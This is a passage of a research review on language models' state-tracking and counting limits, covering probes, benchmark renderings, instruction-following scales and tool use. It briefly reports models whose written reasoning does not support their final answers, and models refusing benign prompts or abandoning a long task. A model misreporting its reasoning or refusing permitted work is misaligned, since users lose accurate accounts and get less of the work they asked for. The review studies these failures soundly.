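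*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) also reports that probes can read a count from Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models while the models answer wrongly. In a row of identical symbols, the count rises with the length of the text, so a probe could be reading the length instead. Dai and Fan checked this by mixing the target symbol with others. Probes found the count and the length along nearly separate directions. Depending on the model, they recovered the count to within one symbol in 43% to 86% of cases, but exactly in only 19% to 29%. The models therefore had a rough count available, rather than an exact one that they failed to report.

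The strongest evidence of a running count comes from an experiment by Dai and Fan. They replaced the activations of the last few symbols in one row with those from a row of another length, then added more symbols. Suppose the first row has 12 symbols, the second has 20, and five more are added to the first. A model that continues from the second row's count will answer 25, while one that counts the symbols in the text will answer 17.

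When the activations for eight symbols were transplanted from a donor row, the open model gpt-oss-20b continued exactly from the donor's count in 10 of 13 cases. Gemma 4 26B, which needed twelve symbols, did so in 9 of 20, and gpt-oss-120b in 7 of 18. Putting a row's own activations back changed nothing. Where the models continued from the donor's count, they were adding to a stored count rather than estimating the length of the whole row again.

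### Finite states or limited precision

The May paper makes the much broader claim that models only imitate rule-following, and treats the collapse as evidence. It describes counting as the use of a finite number of internal states, like counting on fingers.

A system with finitely many states can still follow a rule. A car's odometer has a fixed number of digits, but it applies the same rule at every mile until the digits run out. To show that a model has no such rule, researchers would need evidence that it handles different parts of the count differently, for example that it goes from 20 to 21 in a different way than from 10 to 11. The probes instead showed a regular progression, and the transplants showed that the count at later symbols can build on a count from another row.

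Limited numerical precision would also restrict how high a model can count. Attention averages information from earlier tokens, and the average of identical symbols is the same whether there are 10 or 1,000. A model can get around this if one token differs from the rest. If attention is spread equally over one distinct token and n identical symbols, the distinct token has a weight of 1/(n + 1). Going from 10 to 11 symbols lowers this weight by 0.0076, but going from 100 to 101 lowers it by only 0.0001, so the same small error affects a large count much more. Real models also have position information and many layers, so this example illustrates the difficulty but can't be used to predict where a particular model will fail.

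Bai and Mehrotra, in *Count Me If You Can*, found this crowding in two models with about 30 billion parameters. Average activations for neighbouring large counts were three to six times closer together than for neighbouring small counts. Linear probes could still recover the count when the model answered wrongly, but the activations became less stable near the point where the model produces its answer.

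Random inaccuracy alone would cause a slower decline than GPT-5's. Suppose a model rounds an uncertain estimate to the nearest whole number, and the spread of its estimates grows with the square of the count, roughly as in the attention example. If it is 80% accurate at 98 symbols, it will still be 20% accurate at about 220, whereas GPT-5 fell to that level at 107. A systematic undercount could cause a much faster decline, because every answer becomes wrong once the estimate is more than half a symbol too low. The slower rise in the early layers of the open models would fit an undercount, but GPT-5's activations are not public, so outside researchers cannot check whether the same thing happens in GPT-5.

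Neither explanation by itself predicts errors of exactly 100 that leave the last digit correct. Such errors look more like mistakes in combining parts of a number or groups of symbols. The May paper lists limited precision, the handling of positions, shortcuts in attention and the lack of a running memory among the possible causes, and says that the experiments do not settle which matter.

In the revised version, Dai and Fan replace the claim about finite states with the hypothesis that counting measures "task modeling", the ability to maintain a summary that changes at every step and that no single token records. They say they have not shown that counting is necessary or sufficient for long practical tasks.

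### Short lists and different errors

If all counting failures had one cause, models should make similar mistakes on the same lists. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, by Iyad Ait Hou and colleagues at George Washington University, tests this on seven open models. The lists had 3 to 15 items and were made of common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages, or random strings. Every model received the same 1,300 prompts and had to reply with only a number.

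The models made different kinds of errors. Qwen2.5 32B counted every list of 10 common words correctly but only 5% of those with 11, often answering 12 instead. Gemma 2 27B also tended to replace odd numbers with nearby even ones. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on common words, its count was too low 99% of the time. OLMo 2 32B's errors clustered on a few middle-sized numbers such as 8, 9 and 11. Models in the same family did not always make the same kinds of errors, since the smaller Gemma 2 9B did not favor even numbers.

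All seven models did better on random strings than on common words, even though random strings split into more tokens, so token splitting cannot explain the errors. Random strings are easier to tell apart, which may have helped.

Probes recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases where the models answered wrongly, compared with about 7% after the researchers shuffled the labels. In lists of common words, the number of items is close to the number of tokens, so the probes could be partly detecting the list's length in tokens. Still, the result suggests that much of the necessary information was available before the models answered.

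Ait Hou and colleagues then intervened in a late layer of the models that confused odd and even numbers. They reversed and halved the output of the component that processes each token separately after attention has combined information across tokens. This corrected about 20% of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen2.5 32B and 25% in Qwen2.5 14B, but only about 6% in Gemma 2 27B, so the same mistake can need a different repair in different models. In Qwen2.5 32B, the change also spoiled more answers than it corrected, 182 compared with 84.

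Further training may strengthen these habits. Qwen2.5 32B did better on even-length lists by 47 percentage points before it was trained to follow instructions, and by 77 points afterwards. Rewording the question did not remove the pattern in the models the researchers checked.

Nearly all the errors disappeared when models had to write out the items before giving the total. This was tested on three models, Qwen2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B. This is evidence against a single cause for short-list errors, but it does not show what stops stronger models at 100 or 300 identical symbols.

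### Why thinking helps with sums and rarely with counts

Thinking let models keep a running sum for much longer in Sinha and colleagues' tests, but it usually makes little difference when they count identical symbols. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with thinking on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many output tokens with thinking on.

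Seven of the 77 models gained more than half their capacity, and two lost more than a third. The capacity of several DeepSeek models rose from 10–15 symbols to 70–85 when they had room to think longer. Output limits had cut off sixteen of the thinking models, so Dai and Fan quadrupled those limits, but the median change across all 77 models rose only from zero to one symbol.

The gap between running-sum and counting performance is large for some models and small for others. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps of the sum but could count only about 100 symbols. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 steps and, with thinking, counted 290 symbols. The studies used different accuracy thresholds, but that cannot explain GPT-5's twentyfold gap.

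Dai and Fan tested three thinking models on other step-by-step tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, which could count only 89 symbols, followed a chain of 299 links between words and kept a running total correct for at least 320 updates. GPT-5.6 Terra could count 115 symbols but completed at least 320 steps on both of the other tasks. The limit on counting is therefore not a general limit on applying simple rules, which is hard to reconcile with the May paper's broader conclusion.

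Their explanation is that identical symbols provide no landmarks. In a running sum, a model can write "banana, total 5" and then look for the word after "banana". If it writes "a, total 57", nothing in the row distinguishes the 57th "a" from the others. The model can therefore lose its place in the input even with the total in its notes. Wen and colleagues suspect that something similar happens when models copy repetitive strings.

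The models' written thinking offers some support. Dai and Fan examined 697 traces that led to wrong answers. In 221 of them, the model listed symbols in its own text but continued past the end of the row or stopped at a round number. An experiment with moved objects also fits. After a transplant changed Gemma 4 26B's immediate answers about where the objects were, thinking restored the right location in 38 of 39 cases, because the model could reread the moves and work out the positions again. A row of identical symbols has no such record of separate events to reread.

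However, a lack of landmarks cannot be the whole explanation. In Dai and Fan's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 could copy a row of up to 448 identical symbols exactly, so it should in principle be able to count far beyond 89 by numbering each symbol as it copies. But numbering the symbols might disrupt the copying, or the model might not try this method when asked for only a number.

Many models do not seem to use their thinking to count at all. In 434 of the 697 wrong traces, the final number did not follow from the visible work. One model stopped counting at 93 and wrote, "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which happened to be right. Some providers show only a summary of the thinking, so these traces may omit some work, but they suggest that models often use extra tokens to justify an estimate.

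Landmarks also don't explain why models fail when they answer immediately. In Dai and Fan's mixed sequences, other symbols broke up the row, but the six open models counted the target correctly only 10% to 48% of the time. They handled the same counts easily in rows of identical symbols. In a mixed sequence, the model has to ignore the other symbols as well as count, which may hurt accuracy more than the variety helps.

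A fairer comparison would give models rows of several hundred different words and equally long rows of one repeated symbol, and tell them to write a number beside each item while thinking. If numbering helped only with the different words, the likely cause of the low counting scores would be that identical symbols make it hard to keep one's place. If it helped equally with both, the low scores would be due more to models not choosing to number items unprompted.

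## Whether scores depend on wording, symbols and familiarity

If a test measures how well a model applies a rule, the score should stay the same when only the presentation changes. Copying a variable in computer code is the same operation as copying a spreadsheet cell, and a row of 50 crosses has as many symbols as a row of 50 letters. Yet such changes can reduce a model's accuracy from nearly perfect to no better than guessing. Training on similar tasks can also raise a score, even when every test item is new.

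### The same sequence in six forms

StateBench, the benchmark with four levels of state tracking, presents every sequence in six different ways. The table shows how each version expresses the step of copying a value into temporary storage.

| Rendering | The same update |
|---|---|
| Computer code | `TMP <- b;` |
| Spreadsheet | Copy the current contents of cell B1 into scratch cell. |
| Painted cubes | Paint mixing cube the same color as cube 2. |
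| People in rooms | Taylor moves to Bob's current location. |
| Status lights | Set buffer light to the color currently displayed by light B. |
| RULER | The special magic number for temporary becomes the number currently assigned to silver. |

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports large differences between renderings even for fixed assignment, where a model only has to find a variable's first value. Small models were nearly perfect in the RULER rendering and near chance in the spreadsheet one. The gap was smaller for models with 7 billion parameters, but they too stayed accurate over longer sequences in the RULER rendering than in the spreadsheet one.

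RULER is a public benchmark from 2024 that tests how well models use long texts. StateBench's version of it scatters the updates through an unrelated essay, yet models score higher on it than on the rendering with less distracting text. Models may have seen RULER's stock phrases during training. Its distinctive labels and seven-digit numbers may also be easier to find again than cell A1 and the number 8. The results do not distinguish between these explanations.

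The main results report only each pretrained model's best score across the six renderings. This strengthens the finding that the models fail at assignment by reference, since every model was at chance even in its best rendering. But it makes the high scores on other tasks less convincing. A small model can appear to have mastered fixed assignment even though it fails the same items when they are presented as spreadsheet edits, and the larger models' score of about 90% on reassignment by value is also the best of six.

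Choosing the best score across formats also favors lucky results. Suppose a model guesses among five options on 100 items in each of six formats. Its true accuracy is 20%, but if the six results are independent, the best will average about 25%.

### Changing the symbol or the delimiter

Counting tasks allow a smaller change, since a tester can replace only the repeated letter or the delimiter between letters. Dai and Fan measured the counting capacity of 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and delimiter. The table gives some of the results.

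| Model | a, with commas | b, with commas | α, with commas | a, with spaces | a, with section signs (§) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 292 | 96 | 141 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 301 | 289 | 217 | 349 |
| GPT-5.4 | 189 | 214 | 177 | 125 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 132 | 132 | 132 | 45 | 128 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 89 | 84 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 101 | 101 | 39 | 41 |

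Each figure comes from a single scan, and repeated scans of one model can differ by 20% to 30%, so the differences between GPT-5.4's results for the three letters may be noise. Noise of that size cannot explain a fall from 370 to 42. Llama 4 Maverick counted 55 single letters but only 5 items when each item was "aa".

The models ranked in mostly the same order under different encodings. Dai and Fan attribute 77% of the variance in capacity (on a logarithmic scale) to the model and 6% to the encoding. The 6% understates how much presentation matters because it covers only shifts that all the models share. The remaining 18% combines noise with effects that differ between models. For example, using section signs severely impaired Claude Sonnet 4.6's counting but not Gemini's. Among six open models with similar capacities, the encoding alone accounted for 30% of the variance and the model for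 39%. An arbitrarily chosen encoding is therefore good enough to distinguish a strong counter from a weak one, but not to rank two similar models or determine how far either can count.

Across the 176 scans, the number of tokens per item explained about 1% of the variation in capacity within models. One model's capacity fell by three quarters with section signs, which added only a tenth of a token per item. In the six open models, token counts explained 20% of the variation, but the effect was in an unexpected direction. Spaces halved the number of tokens per item, yet all six models counted less far.

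*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* found an even sharper effect on rows of ten symbols. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B were always right when commas separated the symbols but always wrong when spaces did, giving the same wrong number on all ten runs. Every row with spaces came to ten tokens, so the tokenizer had not merged any symbols. Two larger Qwen models were right in both formats, and Llama 3.2 1B was wrong in both.

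In their May paper, Dai and Fan concluded from such shifts that models have no fully abstract counter that works for every symbol. But the shifts could also occur if a model had such a counter and was worse at recognising where one item ends and the next begins when the delimiter is unusual. In the revised paper, they claim only that capacity belongs to a model under a particular encoding, and the behaviour alone doesn't support a stronger claim.

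Changing the form of the answer had less effect. When seven models had to write the number in English words instead of digits, their capacities ranged from 0.80 to 1.28 times the original, with a median of 1.00.

### Rules for invented languages

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can follow an instruction when the correct answer looks unlike ordinary text. They described the rules of several invented languages, which the models could not have practised, to GPT-4o, Qwen3 with and without thinking, OLMo 2 and Llama 3, and gave no examples. One task was to write a story out of letter pairs that are rare in English. Another was to add an irrelevant second verb to every verb and mark it with the ending *-qw*. The hardest was a translation with about 17 constraints, whose answers consisted mainly of numbers and punctuation.

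Every model followed at least some of the rules to some extent, though the evidence for Llama was weak. The order of difficulty was also nearly the same for all of them. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that any ranking of their rules partly reflects the scoring methods, because the tasks used different measures, such as the share of rare letter pairs or the similarity to an answer key.

In the story task, whether Qwen scored above or below GPT-4o depended on whether the researchers first removed text that was not part of the story. With that text removed, a median of 63% of the letter pairs were rare ones in Qwen's thinking mode. Without this cleaning the figure was 8%, because the model's reasoning in ordinary English counted as part of its answer. GPT-4o scored 57% either way.

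Harder tasks also tended to have sample answers that tokenizers split into more fragments. The three hardest tasks had the three most fragmented answers, and the published rankings of difficulty and fragmentation have a rank correlation of about 0.89. This evidence is weak because it comes from seven tasks, with one hand-edited sample answer for each. Those three tasks are also the only ones whose answers contain no ordinary English, so the number of fragments may simply reflect how unfamiliar the text is. Dai and Fan's results favour this interpretation, because the number of tokens explained so little when only the symbols changed and not the rule.

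### New items and familiar rules

Fresh items rule out memorized answers, but a developer can still train the model on many other items from the same generator. After such training, a high score on new items shows that the model can do this kind of task, but not that it can apply an unfamiliar rule after reading it once.

Training on similar sequences can matter more than model size. On StateBench's reassignment by value task, small Gated DeltaNet models trained on sequences like the benchmark's did better than models about 25 times larger trained on general text.

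Familiarity is harder to establish for commercial models because their training data is secret. Dai and Fan compared models released before and after ARC-AGI-2, a public set of puzzles about patterns on grids. The newer models scored higher, and in May the researchers stated that these models had adapted to the format without getting better at keeping track of a procedure. In the revised version, they present adaptation as one possible explanation, which comparing models by release date cannot establish because newer models differ from older ones in many other ways.

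Whether practice on the tested rule matters depends on what the score is used to show. If a model has practised running sums and now gets new ones right, a user who needs running sums can rely on the score. But a claim that the model follows rules in general requires evidence that the improvement extends to rules it has not practised.

### Training on generated tasks

Some of that evidence comes from training experiments. Most of them use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and a program checks its answers and rewards the correct ones. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025), in *REASONING GYM*, released more than 100 problem generators for this purpose. One produces problems in which the model must spell a word backwards, which is very close to a rule-application test where each letter counts as a step. A model that started with three-letter words and moved to longer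 ones as it improved ended up performing better than one that practised all lengths from the start.

They also trained Qwen2.5 3B on one category of task and tested it on others. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Algorithms | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
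| Logic | Games | 8.4 | 7.6 |
| Algebra | ARC puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 |

Stojanovski and colleagues consider this strong evidence of general reasoning skills, but some of the gain may have come from the training's additional reward for answers in the right format. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that rewarding the format alone substantially improved Qwen2.5 1.5B, a smaller model from the same family, though it did not help Qwen3. Outside the generated tasks, mathematical training raised Qwen's score on the MATH benchmark from 48.5% to 58.2%, but Llama 3.2 3B gained only 1.1 points. On GSM8K both gained half a point, which is less than the margin of error.

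Variety in training seems to help. *RLVE* (2025) trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 generated environments, and all four were more accurate on 50 other environments when trained on more of them. In *Witness* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B practised games whose rules it had to discover and improved on games built from rules left out of training. Discovering a rule is a different skill from applying a stated one many times, so this result bears only indirectly on execution. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), training on puzzles alone also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success on mathematics when the model had several attempts at each problem.

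Training on one subject or rule often carries over poorly to others. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model scored about 97% on a logic test after training on logic, but mostly around 30% after training on other subjects. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained models that read images on games with either standard or inverted rules. Training on one version improved accuracy on new items under the same rule and lowered it under the opposite rule. Models trained on both versions improved on games they had not trained on.

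Even training a model on the rule itself does not always raise its accuracy. *MatheMagic* (2025) trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5 7B on each of nine altered rules of arithmetic. Accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points for some rules, barely changed for others, and fell for one.

A skill may also stay tied to the form in which the model learned it. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) added a repeating block of layers to a model and trained it on rows of symbols. The model could then do very little of the same computation in sentences such as "Ben hands the token to Max" until it was trained on sentences too. The experiment deliberately reproduced the StateBench problem in a model with a known training history.

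These experiments give no safe basis for assuming that training on problems from one generator leaves a test built with another valid, or that such training teaches a general ability. Most of the experiments used small models, and frontier developers may train on far more varied collections of problems.

### When presentation effects show unreliability

A defender of these tests can reply that sensitivity to presentation is a result, not a defect, since the data in a user's spreadsheet won't be formatted like RULER's test items. A model that counts 370 letters separated by commas but only 42 separated by section signs does not count reliably, and a test that used only commas would have hidden this.

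The reply is right when the versions require the same work, are equally clear, and produce scores that differ by more than those from repeated runs. Dai and Fan's delimiters nearly meet these conditions. The reply also applies to claims about rule-following in general, because a single clear exception can refute them.

Comparing two versions of a test fails when the new version adds a task. A model without access to the letters inside a token has a reading problem, and Qwen's fall from 63% to 8% came entirely from the scoring. The near-chance spreadsheet results are an intermediate case. Fixed assignment involves no updating, so a small model that fails it has probably misinterpreted the task, and the result is little evidence of how well it would carry out repeated steps.

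Including a one-step item in every format would help to distinguish trouble understanding the task from trouble carrying out many steps. If a model gets single steps right in both code and spreadsheets but fails sooner in spreadsheets as the sequence grows, the format is affecting execution. If it fails the single step in one format, the longer items in that format measure comprehension.

### Controls for a careful test

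Designers should present the same items in several formats and publish the score for each, along with the average and the worst. If they want to report a best format, they can choose it on one set of items and measure its score on another. They also need to repeat runs in at least one format to distinguish the effects of presentation from ordinary variation between runs.

A program should solve every rendering from its text alone and check that the answers agree. Petty and colleagues print an example of the code rendering in which all five listed final values are one too low. The assignments leave *a* at 10 and *b* at 59, for instance, but the listed values are 9 and 58. This may be a misprint, but if the generator made the same error, a model that tracked the code correctly would be at a disadvantage.

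The grader also needs to be run on both raw and cleaned answers, as Zimmerman and colleagues did where they could, to reveal discrepancies like Qwen's. Token counts for each symbol show whether a change in wording also changed the input's length.

Testers who use a model through another company should confirm which model is answering. Dai and Fan scanned 13 model names sold by one reseller. All eight Claude names led to the same model, and the five GPT and Grok names led to a single small OpenAI model, as the operator later confirmed. Comparing wordings on such a service would be of little use.

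To test whether scores depend on familiarity, a designer has to change the rule, not just the items. The designer can pair a common rule with a rare one that takes the same work, such as shifting letters by 13 places and by 12, and compare the scores at each length. Designers should also keep some rules private until the test. Publishing a generator lets other researchers check the results, but it also gives developers an unlimited supply of practice items.

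## How synthetic scores relate to natural-text benchmarks and real work

People are more likely to want a model to write a report that meets a list of requirements, or to work on a program for hours, than to count crosses or shift letters. For them, a rule-application test is useful only if its scores help predict how well a model does such work. Researchers have looked for a connection by counting instructions in ordinary writing tasks and by comparing models' synthetic scores with their results on other benchmarks.

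### Counting instructions in writing tasks

In ordinary text, the nearest equivalent of a step count is the number of instructions a model has to follow at once. Increasing that number usually changes other things too. The IFEval benchmark uses different writing tasks for different numbers of instructions, so a model may score lower with three instructions than with one because the tasks differ. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) found that tension and conflict between instructions grow with their number and are an important reason why performance falls.

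Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues controlled for some of this in *When Instructions Multiply* (2025). They took 216 writing tasks from IFEval and added one to ten instructions to each, such as including a certain word or avoiding commas. Their software rejected known conflicts, such as requiring both all capitals and all lower case. All ten models followed the whole list less often as it grew.

They also had GPT-4o judge answers that a program had already checked. The table shows the share of answers that each method accepted as following every instruction.

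| Instructions | Program | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.4% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 21.3% | 65.7% |

The judge scored the models too high, and it also changed how their scores fell as instructions were added. If success on each instruction is independent of the others, the program's results imply that the models followed 89% of individual instructions when there were five and 86% when there were ten. The judge's results imply 96% in both cases, so a researcher who relied on the judge would conclude that individual instructions don't get harder to follow as the list grows.

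Even the program's results do not completely isolate the effect of the number of instructions. Some instructions are harder than others, and prompts with ten probably contain a different mix from prompts with five, because Harada and colleagues drew compatible instructions from a pool of only 15. The number of instructions was still a good predictor of difficulty. A formula using only that number estimated the share of fully correct answers with an error of about 10%, even for new combinations.

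### Five hundred required words

Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, used much more similar instructions. Their benchmark, IFScale, asks for a business report that includes between 10 and 500 required words, and a program checks for each word. When 500 words were required, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Models were more likely to leave out words that came late in the list.

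*Instruction Capacity* reports, in its review of earlier work, that the models' accuracy declined in different ways. The thinking models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o's accuracy fell fastest at the start.

These scores are out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun by Arize, a company that sells monitoring software for AI agents. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize extended the list to thousands. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip, whereas DeepSeek V4 Pro left out nearly half the words on a list of 2,000.

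At these lengths the models failed for different reasons. DeepSeek left words out. Claude Opus 4.7 refused many prompts, apparently because combinations of words triggered a safety filter, and Arize had to remove words that might seem dangerous. Beyond 5,000 words, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used up its output limit on thinking and wrote little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and wrote that a coherent report with so many required words was impractical, which would be a reasonable response to a client. All of these failures lower the score, but only DeepSeek's omissions clearly show that a model lost track of its instructions.

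The high scores also seem to contradict Wen and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to copy strings of at most about 4,000 symbols. Much of the apparent contradiction comes from the scoring. Wen and colleagues counted a copy as correct only if every symbol matched. A report that includes 99% of 5,000 required words would fail a similarly strict test because it lacks 50 of them. Their strings were also highly repetitive, while the required words are all different and may appear in any order.

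### What natural text adds

IFScale's task looks natural, but its rule is still simple and exact. Instructions for real agents are much less uniform. *AGENTIF* (2025) collects instructions that average 1,723 words and about 12 constraints. Some constraints concern the content or style of an answer, some concern tool use, and some apply only under a certain condition. *Instruction Capacity* reports that even the best model followed every constraint in fewer than 30% of cases.

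If the constraints were independent, a success rate of about 90% on each would produce a score of 30%. So the low score may not mean that models get worse as constraints accumulate. They may often fail a constraint even when it is the only one, for instance because they misjudge whether its condition applies. A rule-application test deliberately removes this kind of difficulty.

Lee measured how hard a single step can be in real records. Software projects keep a log of each reported problem, with fields such as the release that should fix it. A developer might comment "moving this to the next release" without naming the release. Lee gave several systems 500 free-form comments from public Apache projects and checked whether the systems could identify the value each developer recorded.

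| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Hand-written parser | 4.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, reading the whole record | 9.6% |
| Guessing from how common each value is | 61.0% |
| Small Qwen model trained on similar records | 68.8% |

The trained model did only slightly better than guessing from frequencies. When comments stated the change explicitly, its accuracy was 92% and the parser's was 85%. The same GPT-6.1 Terra read every swap correctly in Lee's generated documents, where each line names the two people who change rooms. A perfect score on such documents is therefore weak evidence that a model can keep a real project log up to date, because much of the difficulty there is in understanding each entry.

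### Comparing scores across models

Another approach is to check whether models that do well on a synthetic test also do well elsewhere. In their May paper on counting repeated symbols, Dai and Fan compared models' counting capacity with their scores on 47 public benchmarks. They described the correlations with the main benchmarks as weak to moderate and concluded that leaderboards are "largely blind to fundamental procedural reliability".

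In the revised paper, Dai and Fan report a correlation of 0.24 with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and 0.31 with SWE-bench Verified, in which models repair faults in real software. A correlation of 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between models. The correlation with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is higher at 0.60, but it disappears once they control for general capability, using an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks.

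A weak correlation alone fits two explanations equally well. The benchmarks may fail to measure an ability that matters for real work, as Dai and Fan argued in May, or counting identical symbols may depend on something that real work rarely needs.

Dai and Fan found that counting capacity was more strongly related to the time horizon published by the evaluation group METR. The horizon measures how long a task a model can complete. Among 24 models, the correlation was 0.74 after controlling for the Epoch index. They searched 66 benchmarks, and a search that wide will produce some high correlations by chance, but this one remained significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons.

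Counting capacity may still be of little use for predicting the METR horizon. Adding it to the Epoch index improved predictions by 0.06 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, but the margin of error ran from −0.24 to 0.30. Dai and Fan acknowledge that the link lacks a clear explanation, because agents can keep notes rather than hold a count silently. Model size could be a common cause, since it correlates with counting capacity at 0.69 among the 103 models whose sizes are public.

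Anthropic's Opus models would make a good test because their counting capacity fell sharply between versions 4.6 and 4.7. If counting capacity limits long tasks, version 4.7 should have a shorter time horizon than we would expect from its other abilities.

The evidence from ARC-AGI-2, the set of grid puzzles, weakened between the two versions of the paper. In May, Dai and Fan reported that among models trained after the puzzles came out, scores rose almost linearly with the logarithm of counting capacity. They inferred that these scores now depended on how well the models could keep track of a procedure. The revised paper has 29 such models, and the correlation is only 0.29 after controlling for general capability. With so few models, that could easily be chance.

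Other synthetic tests agree only partly with counting. Dai and Fan had models follow four objects through a series of swaps. With thinking off, counting capacity and tracking capacity correlated at 0.66 across 22 models, but only at 0.31 without the five Anthropic models. Turning thinking on typically made tracking capacity 4.6 times as high but hardly changed counting capacity. If two synthetic tests of state tracking can differ this much, neither score can be used as a measure of a model's general reliability.

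### State tracking in Python functions

A benchmark can also be relevant because the same kind of work occurs in practice. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* compares StateBench's sequences with functions from CRUXEval, which tests whether models understand short Python programs. For each function, Petty and colleagues traced the lines it executes for a given input, writing out every pass through a loop separately. They then calculated the function's sensitivity, the share of steps that can affect the result.

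Most functions were close to one end of the scale or the other. Some resemble the thermostat log, where few steps matter, and others resemble the running score, where nearly all steps do. Petty and colleagues conclude that a test of code understanding needs to include the harder kind of state tracking.

Sensitivity is only a rough guide to this kind of state tracking, however. The mathematical link between the two applies to sequences that keep getting longer, while a program can be very short. Suppose a function removes the spaces from a word and then converts it to capitals. Changing the word at either step could change the result, so the sensitivity is 1, yet the function is easy to follow and repeating either operation has no further effect. The CRUXEval result shows that code often contains steps that all matter, but not that it contains thousands of them. Petty and colleagues leave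 open how common such state tracking is in other natural data.

### Easy questions and consistent answers

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) studied reliability with questions that resemble ordinary requests. They wrote 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four close variants.

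The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, these five averaged about 86%. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gives four correct answers in a row only 89% of the time.

Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if the failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. Because the prompts are not a random sample of easy requests, a score of 97% doesn't mean that a model fails 3% of everyday requests.

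Reliability here means getting separate short tasks right every time, whereas a step count measures how long a single task can become before a model fails. Each try on Humanity's First Exam starts afresh, so an early mistake can't spoil later work, and there is no long sequence in which a model could lose its place. A model could therefore pass every family and still lose count at 100 symbols, while another could keep a running sum for thousands of steps but regularly misread pictures.

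Misread images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and more thinking helped much less with images than with text. Only 32 of the 544 prompts are in the category closest to rule application, in which models manipulate symbols strictly by rule and ignore their meaning. The overall score is therefore a poor measure of how well models execute rules. It does show that models do not always get single steps right in ordinary use, which matters when estimating how they will do on long tasks.

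### Letting a program do the work

A model that can run code does not need to track a thousand updates itself. Lee tested code on the documents in which five people swap rooms. A regular expression (a pattern for finding text) picked out the two names in each line, and a short program applied the swaps. This solved all 15 documents exactly and took about a quarter of a millisecond for 1,000 swaps. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also solved the documents of that length by thinking, but it took more than two minutes and cost about 33 cents per document. Models that could write and run code also got most of the StateBench items right.

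Sinha and colleagues reply that many steps in real reasoning are too fuzzy for a program. In the project logs, the parser could interpret fewer than one free-form comment in 20, which supports their point. But a model can interpret each step and leave a program to combine them, so it doesn't have to carry out the whole procedure alone. When Lee divided the room-swap task this way, seven models, including the small and fairly old GPT-4.1 mini, solved every document. Sonnet's time for 1,000 swaps fell from 136 seconds to 10.

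This arrangement still needs a model that can repeat a simple step many times without error. Two models with 4 billion parameters misread one or two of about 5,000 swaps, but each solved only three of the five longest documents. To get all of 1,000 swaps right 95% of the time, a model can misread at most about one in 20,000. Tests with separate steps, such as letter shifting and word replacement, come closest to measuring this reliability. They may therefore be more relevant to a model with tools than the running sum is, because a program can keep the total.

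Sinha and colleagues also point out that calling tools in the right order is itself a procedure. Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment supports this, since the model often failed to reach the right result even though tools did the arithmetic. State tracking therefore still matters when the model passes results from one tool to the next. A single program that runs all the steps avoids the problem, but someone has to recognise that such a program would work.

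Some work doesn't suit an external program. Lee gave GPT-6.1 Terra 150 questions about facts that changed over the course of long chat histories. It answered 94.7% correctly on its own and 86.0% when a program tracked the changes. Models evidently do useful state tracking without tools. But this result only weakly supports testing models on thousands of identical steps, because a fact in a conversation rarely changes that many times, and the hard part may be recognising a change mentioned in passing.

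Testing without tools is most justified when the aim is to understand the model itself. Someone choosing a model for bookkeeping should test it with the tools it will have.

### Tests between the two kinds

Some benchmarks keep a countable number of steps but make the steps more varied. Dreyfuss, Abu Nassar and colleagues (2025), in *PACIFIC*, chain together small operations that a first-year computer science student could work out by hand. Each operation uses the result of the one before. A chain might start with the number 4 and require these steps:

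- Find the next perfect square, which is 9.
- Divide by 7 and use the remainder, 2, to pick a day of the week, counting from Sunday as 0. This gives "tuesday".
- Replace each letter with the one before it in the alphabet, which gives "stdrczx".

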